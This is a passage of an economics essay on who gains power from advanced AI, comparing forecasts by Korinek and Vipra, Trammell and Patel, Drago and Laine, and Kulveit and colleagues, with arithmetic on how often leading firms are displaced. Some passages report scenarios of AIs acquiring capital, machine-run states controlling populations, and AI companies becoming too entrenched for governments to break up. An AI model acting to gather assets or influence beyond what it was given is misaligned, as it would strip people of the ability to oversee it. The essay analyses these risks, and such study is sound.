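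Even if consumers gain the most, they may not gain any power. Someone who gets excellent legal advice for $20 a month is better off, but has no control over who else can get it or what it costs next year.

### A few model makers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that if a company built AGI, the market for AI models would become the whole economy. If a few companies controlled that market, they would have unprecedented power.

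Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, an earlier version of the paper, explains why only a few companies might make these models. A company can spread development costs over many users, and one company can make several models more cheaply than several companies can make one each. Early leaders have an advantage, and talent, data and computing power are scarce. These conditions favour a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several.

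Korinek and Vipra's own evidence shows how quickly a technical lead can disappear. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had made better models, according to a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and choose one. The ranking converts a difference of *D* points into the higher-rated model's chance of winning:

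1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it only a 55 per cent chance of producing the preferred answer. It led the original GPT-4, the clear leader just over a year earlier, by 154 points, which gave it about a 71 per cent chance.

Anthropic briefly took first place in the ranking in March 2024, but OpenAI kept its lead among business customers for about two more years.

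Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can compete. Their forecast can still hold if newcomers replace the current leaders, as long as the number of leading companies stays small.

A newer forecast depends more on the leader keeping its position. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a data flywheel, in which a model's users produce data that improve the model, which then attracts more users. If this effect is strong enough relative to how quickly the data lose their value, the market tends towards monopoly. Below that threshold, several companies can compete. The industry was below it when developers trained mainly on public text, but the paper argues that training on people's feedback and model-written text pushes the industry above it.

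OpenAI's history since 2023 doesn't fit the flywheel argument well. OpenAI had by far the most users, so its flywheel should have been the strongest, but Anthropic overtook it among businesses. The flywheel may work only within one kind of use, such as programming, where Anthropic had many customers early on.

Having few suppliers also doesn't guarantee high profits. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration isn't a reliable measure of market power, because it can be high when efficient firms have won customers. In late 2024, many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

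### Owners of capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once AI and robots can replace all human work, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at that point, or to their heirs, unless governments cooperate to tax capital heavily. They don't try to predict which firms will win.

Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulated capital, each extra machine earned less and wages rose.

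Whether this correction continues depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily firms can use capital in place of labour. In a standard model with *K* units of capital and *L* workers,

capital income / labour income = *b* × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where *b* is a constant. Suppose capital owners start with 40 per cent of all income and capital per worker doubles. If σ is 0.5, their share falls to 25 per cent. If σ is 2, it rises to about 49 per cent. Most studies put σ below 1 in the past, and Trammell and Patel expect AI to push it above 1.

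Capital is also far more concentrated than wages. The wealthiest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. More fast-growing young companies stay private, so ordinary investors have less access to them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. For that to happen, either workers would have to be worse than machines at everything, with no comparative advantage left, or capital would have to keep growing without limit. In the example above, with σ at 2, a hundredfold increase in capital per worker raises the owners' share to 87 per cent, leaving workers with 13 per cent of a much larger total.

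Albrecht also points out that fast progress makes AI equipment obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for capital in general. If savers want a return of 4 per cent a year after that loss, a chip has to earn about 34 per cent of its value a year, while most capital has to earn only 9 to 14 per cent. If chips can't keep earning that much as their number grows, people will stop adding more. Owners also have to keep paying to replace their chips as newer ones displace them.

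Other critics doubt that the rich would keep their property at all. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that the forecast rests on an unstated assumption that the world will be stable enough for people to pass their wealth to their descendants. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues in a comment on the essay that AIs would probably end up owning the capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AIs would know better than people which ones to buy. In 2026, the economist Paul Krugman was also sceptical of the more extreme predictions about capital and labour, and worried more about people whose skills lose their value.

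### States that no longer need their citizens

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is mainly about what governments and companies would do if they stopped needing workers. Today a government that builds schools gets some of the money back in taxes, because educated people earn more. If AI did the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would lose that reason to invest in people.

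The comparison is with countries that depend on oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman spent heavily on public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept most of the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, did better than either, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

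Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

Only part of their forecast relies on lasting advantages. They say that people who hold a lot of capital when AI replaces labour will have a "permanent advantage", and that the AI laboratories will collect rents from the whole economy. A laboratory that loses its lead can't keep collecting them. But a government can tax the laboratory's replacement just as easily, much as an oil state can change drilling companies.

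Norway's example also weakens the prediction, because countries that were democracies before they had oil tended to remain democracies. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could get easier while democracy lasts, since governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard. But owners could move their capital to countries with lower taxes.

It is harder to say whether democracy would last. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could do damage, even if nobody needed their work. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and would give that state a reason to control its population more tightly.

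Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture and government. States need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials, soldiers and judges, who can refuse orders. Companies need people as workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, each institution has less reason to serve people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. People could remain comfortable while losing influence, or eventually struggle to afford land and energy that machines use more profitably.

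Competition between firms drives the outcome in this forecast, so displacement makes it worse. A company whose managers insist on checking every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. If firms are displaced more often, those that keep people in charge will disappear sooner.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while governments still needed human soldiers and officials, those people would keep much of their influence.

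### What a yearly risk of displacement does to a forecast

If a leading firm has a chance *h* of losing its position each year, its chance of holding the position for *n* years without a break is

(1 − *h*)^*n*

At 10 per cent a year, it has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

| Yearly chance of losing the position | Still held after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
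| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

The 10 per cent is an illustration, but it is fairly close to what the historical cases suggest. Six of the eleven intermediaries, or about 55 per cent (interval 28 to 79 per cent), lost their positions after the next technology arrived. If such a technology arrived every ten years, the yearly risk would be between about 3 and 14 per cent. If one arrived every five years, as seems possible with AI, the risk would roughly double.

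When the leader's yearly risk of being displaced is uncertain, it is more likely to stay ahead for a long time than the average risk suggests. Suppose there is an even chance that the true yearly risk is 2 per cent or 18 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, but compared with a known risk of 10 per cent, the chance of lasting ten years rises from 35 to 48 per cent, and the chance of lasting twenty rises from 12 to 34 per cent. Almost all of the twenty-year survivors come from the low-risk case. A forecaster who thinks one company might have an unusually strong position therefore shouldn't just apply an average rate to it.

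A leader can also regain its position. OpenAI repeatedly released a better model soon after a competitor took first place. If a displaced leader has a 5 per cent chance of returning each year, today's leader has about a 46 per cent chance of being in front in ten years, while its chance of keeping the lead throughout is still 35 per cent.

Suppose the leading position earns $10 billion a year for twenty years, or $200 billion in all. If today's leader has a 10 per cent chance of losing the lead each year after the first, and can't regain it, it can expect to earn about $88 billion of that. Its successors can expect the other $112 billion. The risk therefore cuts the forecast for today's leader by more than half but doesn't change the forecast for leaders as a group.

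How much premise 5 matters therefore varies a lot between forecasts.

| Forecast | What has to last | Effect of more frequent displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers gain most (Nordhaus) | Competition that lowers prices | Usually helps consumers |
| A few model makers gain (Korinek and Vipra) | A small number of leading firms | Weakens predictions about named firms |
| Capital owners gain (Trammell and Patel) | Property rights and good investments | Little, if owners hold shares in the successors |
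| States stop needing workers (Drago and Laine) | Tax income from AI | Little, if the state can tax the successors |
| Institutions stop serving people (Kulveit and colleagues) | Pressure to hand decisions to AI | Makes the outcome more likely |

### Owners who move to the next technology

Yahoo lost its position in web search to Google, but most of the value its shareholders had left came from a stake in another company, the online retailer Alibaba. In 2005 Yahoo gave $1 billion and its Chinese business for about 40 per cent of Alibaba. Verizon bought Yahoo's main internet business for about $4.5 billion in 2017, when the Alibaba shares that Yahoo's owners still had were worth more than $50 billion. That was well below Yahoo's peak value of about $125 billion in 2000, so the shares made up for only part of the loss.

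Money from earlier companies is also funding AI. By late 2024, Microsoft had put almost $14 billion into OpenAI, and Alphabet had owned DeepMind for a decade. Musk had money from earlier companies when he founded xAI. Cursor's owners, who received $60 billion in SpaceX shares, can sell some of those shares and invest in whatever threatens SpaceX.

But many rich people have failed to make this kind of move. Trammell and Patel themselves note that the Industrial Revolution shifted wealth, and eventually political power, from landowners to the middle class. Landowners could have sold fields and bought factories. Some invested in railways, and others had coal under their land, but many kept most of their money in farmland, and their rents fell when cheap foreign grain arrived in the late nineteenth century. An owner has to recognise the next technology while it is still cheap and be willing to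 sell the assets that made the family rich.

New companies also make new people rich. Founders and early employees keep some of the shares, so people who were already rich can't take all the gains. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when AI can start and run companies by itself, because an investor could then own the AI entrepreneur too. It was still happening in 2026, as with the founders of Cursor. But most people own too few shares to benefit much from turnover among firms.

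### Using a short lead to get a long one

The telephone company that became AT&T began with a temporary advantage from Alexander Graham Bell's main patents, which expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered the business, and by 1907 they had nearly half of America's telephones. But AT&T had used its early years to start a long-distance network, which it generally wouldn't let competitors use. It also bought many of those competitors. In 1913 it settled an antitrust dispute by agreeing to connect independent companies and limit its purchases. It then operated as a regulated near-monopoly until the government broke it up in 1984.

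A model maker could similarly use a temporary lead to sign long contracts, buy up computing power or persuade governments to adopt safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If AI also speeds up AI research, even a few months' lead could be worth more than AT&T's patents were.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work. AT&T lost almost half the market within fifteen years of its patents expiring, so patents alone didn't protect it. It needed the government's consent to keep its position, and the government later withdrew that consent. The United States had a much more dangerous lead between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A country or company may be unable to use its lead to stop rivals, or may decide that doing so isn't worth it.

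With AI, these reasons depend partly on whether governments can still act independently. When the US government broke up AT&T in 1984, the company didn't supply most of the government's revenue or run its police and courts. If an AI company did, it would be much harder for officials to break up, and voters would have less power to make them try.
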